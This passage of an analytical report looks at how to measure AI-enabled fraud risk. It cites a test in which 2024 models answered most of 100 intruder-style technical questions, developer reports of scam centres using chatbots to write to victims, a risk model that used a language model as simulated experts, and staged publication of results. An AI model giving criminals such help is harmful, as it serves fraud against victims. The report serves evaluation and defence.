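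Lukošiūtė and Swanda think researchers have made this kind of mistake before with adversarial examples, which are images altered by tiny calculated amounts so that software misreads them. Thousands of papers study these images, but the two know of no documented case in which a criminal used one to do harm, and people who want to fool a camera tend to use something simpler, such as a mask.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's own experiment shows how much a model's test score can differ from the risk it is judged to pose. They wrote 100 neutrally phrased technical questions of the kind an intruder might ask and gave them to three leading 2024 models. On average, the models answered more than 90 percent of the questions, and they answered between 33 and 55 percent correctly, depending on the model. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the danger as only moderate because the help sped up known techniques but didn't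 greatly cut costs or let novices carry out whole attacks.

The objection is strong against an alarm based on message cost, and the 2023 record supports it. It is weaker against an alarm based on cost per success, which should include domain names, labor and moving money. If one of those is the bottleneck, cheaper writing will barely change the total and won't trigger the alarm. Lukošiūtė and Swanda themselves recommend adding economic measures to evaluations, and praise Heiding and colleagues for doing so.

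The complaint figures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a criminal who replaces a thousand crude emails with a hundred good ones may steal more while generating fewer complaints. Lukošiūtė and Swanda, writing in early 2025, also allow for another explanation, that criminals were adopting the models slowly. There is now more evidence on that.

### What criminals have done with the models

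Developers' reports on the accounts they close show that fraudsters use language models, mostly to do familiar work faster. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Most of them used the models within their existing methods, to translate and to write messages and social media posts. Some went further, pasting in what appeared to be a target's replies and asking ChatGPT to continue the conversation as an invented investment expert. One scam center in Myanmar also used it to draw up schedules and assign desks and dormitory places.

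Some attempts are more automated. Anthropic (2025) reported a romance scam bot, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, run from Cambodia and aimed at young men in Indonesia, that combined an automated chatbot with people typing prompts by hand.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, likely based around the Cambodian city of Poipet, that used ChatGPT to write to targets in romance, investment and gambling scams. Its members also used ChatGPT to make advertisements for "chatter" jobs, with flights, meals and housing included. The network was still recruiting people to chat, so it had not replaced them with a model, even though befriending victims takes most of the labor in these scams. It may have dealt with hundreds of targets, and its members wrote of victims losing thousands of dollars, though OpenAI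 could not verify those losses.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, again includes scams and fraud among its areas of misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that all the misuse involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except one case of copying a model's abilities, which involved the stronger Fable or Mythos class. An evaluator who tested only the strongest models would therefore have missed the ones criminals were using.

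These reports show that criminals do use language models, but they are a poor measure of how common this is. Developers see only their own customers, and they find more misuse when they look harder. Criminals who run open-weight models on their own machines don't appear at all. OpenAI gives a rough indication of scale in its report that people ask ChatGPT to help them identify scams millions of times a month, up to three times as often as others use it for scams. Taken literally, that implies at least 650,000 fraudulent uses a month (own calculation, reading "millions" as at least two million). The ratio is a poor guide to the balance of harm, because one fraudulent message can go to thousands of people, while one check protects a single person.

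Security companies' figures are best treated as leads to follow up, because the companies sell protection against the attacks they count and can't reliably tell who wrote a well-written message. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) noted that attackers were becoming more productive at social engineering, and its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described a shift to "industrial-scale application" of the models. Google sells security services, and neither statement gives evaluators a number to compare with a threshold. Either would be a good reason to ask banks what they are seeing.

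### The bottleneck of moving stolen money

A criminal who deceives a thousand people still needs somewhere for them to send their money. Police can trace bank accounts in the criminal's own name, and banks can freeze accounts in anyone's name. If a group has only enough accounts to receive 50 payments a week, it gains little from cheaper messages that persuade 500 people a week to pay.

Two cases in the FBI report suggest that thieves can be short of usable bank accounts even when they succeed in deceiving their victims. In March 2025, a Missouri victim who was buying a property wired over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI's recovery team had the account frozen and found that other victims had paid into it. In April, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. Because of the freeze, the bank holding the account questioned the transfer, and the city's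 bank recalled it.

That team handled 3,900 incidents in 2025 and froze $679 million, or 58 percent, of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to steal. If banks stopped the same share of all fraud, each success would cost an attacker 2.4 times as much. But the team handled large cases, averaging about $298,000, and the amount it froze equals less than 4 percent of the year's reported losses to cyber-enabled fraud (own calculations). Criminals can also bypass banks by using cryptocurrency, which played a part in 84 percent of the losses to investment fraud (own calculation).

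This bottleneck supports Lukošiūtė and Swanda's objection, but criminals get past it partly through social engineering. The account owner in the Missouri case was also a victim, deceived by an overpayment scam and told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The FBI's definitions of romance and employment fraud both cover tricking people into laundering money. A model that is good at winning trust could recruit more such people. Anthropic's cases also include an AI-powered service for synthetic identities, which might help criminals open accounts.

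An evaluator should therefore include the price of a usable account in the cost per success, estimated from what investigators and banks learn in real cases. Evaluators could also track that price as a second measure. If messages become cheap while accounts stay scarce, criminals will bid against each other for accounts and the price should rise. If both get cheaper, the supply of accounts is limiting criminals less, and evaluators should take the warning more seriously.

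### From test scores to expected losses

A threshold marks the point at which an attack becomes profitable, but it doesn't measure how much harm would follow. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025) tries to estimate that harm. It also criticizes the usual practice of tying safeguards to a capability score, arguing that the score doesn't show how much risk a safeguard removes. Heiding, whose profit model appeared earlier, and Swanda both co-wrote the paper, so one of the objectors helped develop a possible answer.

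The model multiplies four factors:

expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

In the invented phone-call example, if 500 criminals each made 2,000 calls a year, 2.5 percent of calls succeeded and each victim lost $400, annual losses would be $10 million. If a better model raised the number of criminals from 500 to 600, the calls each made to 3,000 and the success rate to 3 percent, annual losses would reach $21.6 million (own calculations).

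The researchers built nine such scenarios, including one of phishing by amateurs. For each scenario, they first used past cases and official data to estimate the factors without AI. They then showed experts the hardest task an AI system could complete on a standard hacking test, and asked how each factor would change if criminals had that system. Each expert gave a best guess and a range. A computer drew thousands of combinations from those ranges to produce a spread of possible losses.

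The weakest step is converting test scores into factors. The two tests consist of hacking puzzles and flaws in real software, and neither involves deceiving anyone. According to the paper, no suitable test of social engineering was available. Yet phishing showed the largest increase of the nine scenarios at late-2025 AI abilities.

That estimate came from a language model rather than human experts. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists invited took part, and they worked only on a ransomware scenario. For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary experts, and one specialist checked the results for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, where the two groups could be compared, the simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the real experts. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower,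 and the increases in total risk calculated from the two sets of estimates could differ more than tenfold.

Some results look like artifacts of the method. In two scenarios, the estimated risk fell when criminals gained AI. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts' predictions that current tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to their ranges being narrower than those in the starting estimates, which excluded the rare large losses.

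Errors also compound because the model multiplies four factors. If an expert overestimates each factor by 30 percent, the total is almost three times too high (own calculation). The model assumes that defenders don't respond and that criminals get past every safeguard, so it can't show whether defenses are keeping up. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

The structure is still worth borrowing. A field test can replace the experts' guess at the success rate, and bank records can supply the damage per success. Nobody can measure the number of attackers or attempts in advance, so the evaluator can report losses for a low, middle and high guess at each. If even the high guesses give losses smaller than the cost of the planned response, the bank has a good reason to wait despite the warning.

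### Publishing the results

Publishing the series lets other researchers find mistakes and warns small firms that have no contact with the evaluator. Publication also makes it harder for a developer or bank to ignore an inconvenient result. But a criminal could use the same figures to learn which model is cheapest, which group is easiest to deceive, and when an attack becomes profitable.

How much a published result helps criminals depends on what they already know. Lukošiūtė and Swanda released their full set of questions, arguing that companies had already documented such misuse and that open research improves defenses. That argument is strong for publishing a general cost figure, because a working fraud group knows its own costs better than any evaluator. It is weaker for publishing a ranking of models by cost per success, which would save a newcomer weeks of trial and error, or a finding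 that one bank stops far fewer payments than its competitors.

The best compromise is to publish different parts at different times:

| Information | Who gets it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, second measure and planned response | Everyone | Before the first test |
| Cost trend for each type of attack, with its margin of error | Everyone | After each round |
| Names of the cheapest models | Their developers and regulators | At once |
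| Names of the cheapest models | Everyone | After the developers have had time to respond |
| Weaknesses of a particular bank or employer | That organization and its regulator | At once |
| Messages, scripts and working tools | Reviewers under a confidentiality agreement | On request |
| Past false alarms and misses | Everyone | Every year |

Announcing the threshold is better than keeping it secret, because whoever holds a secret threshold can change it after seeing the result. A developer could still tune its safeguards until a model just passes an announced threshold, but the evaluator can limit this by keeping the exact test tasks private.

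Delays in publishing need a fixed end date, or a company could keep an embarrassing result private indefinitely. In the phone example, six months would match the time banks and firms need to change their checks. If criminals are already using the method, the evaluator should warn the people at risk immediately, since a delay would protect only the organizations that had failed to act.
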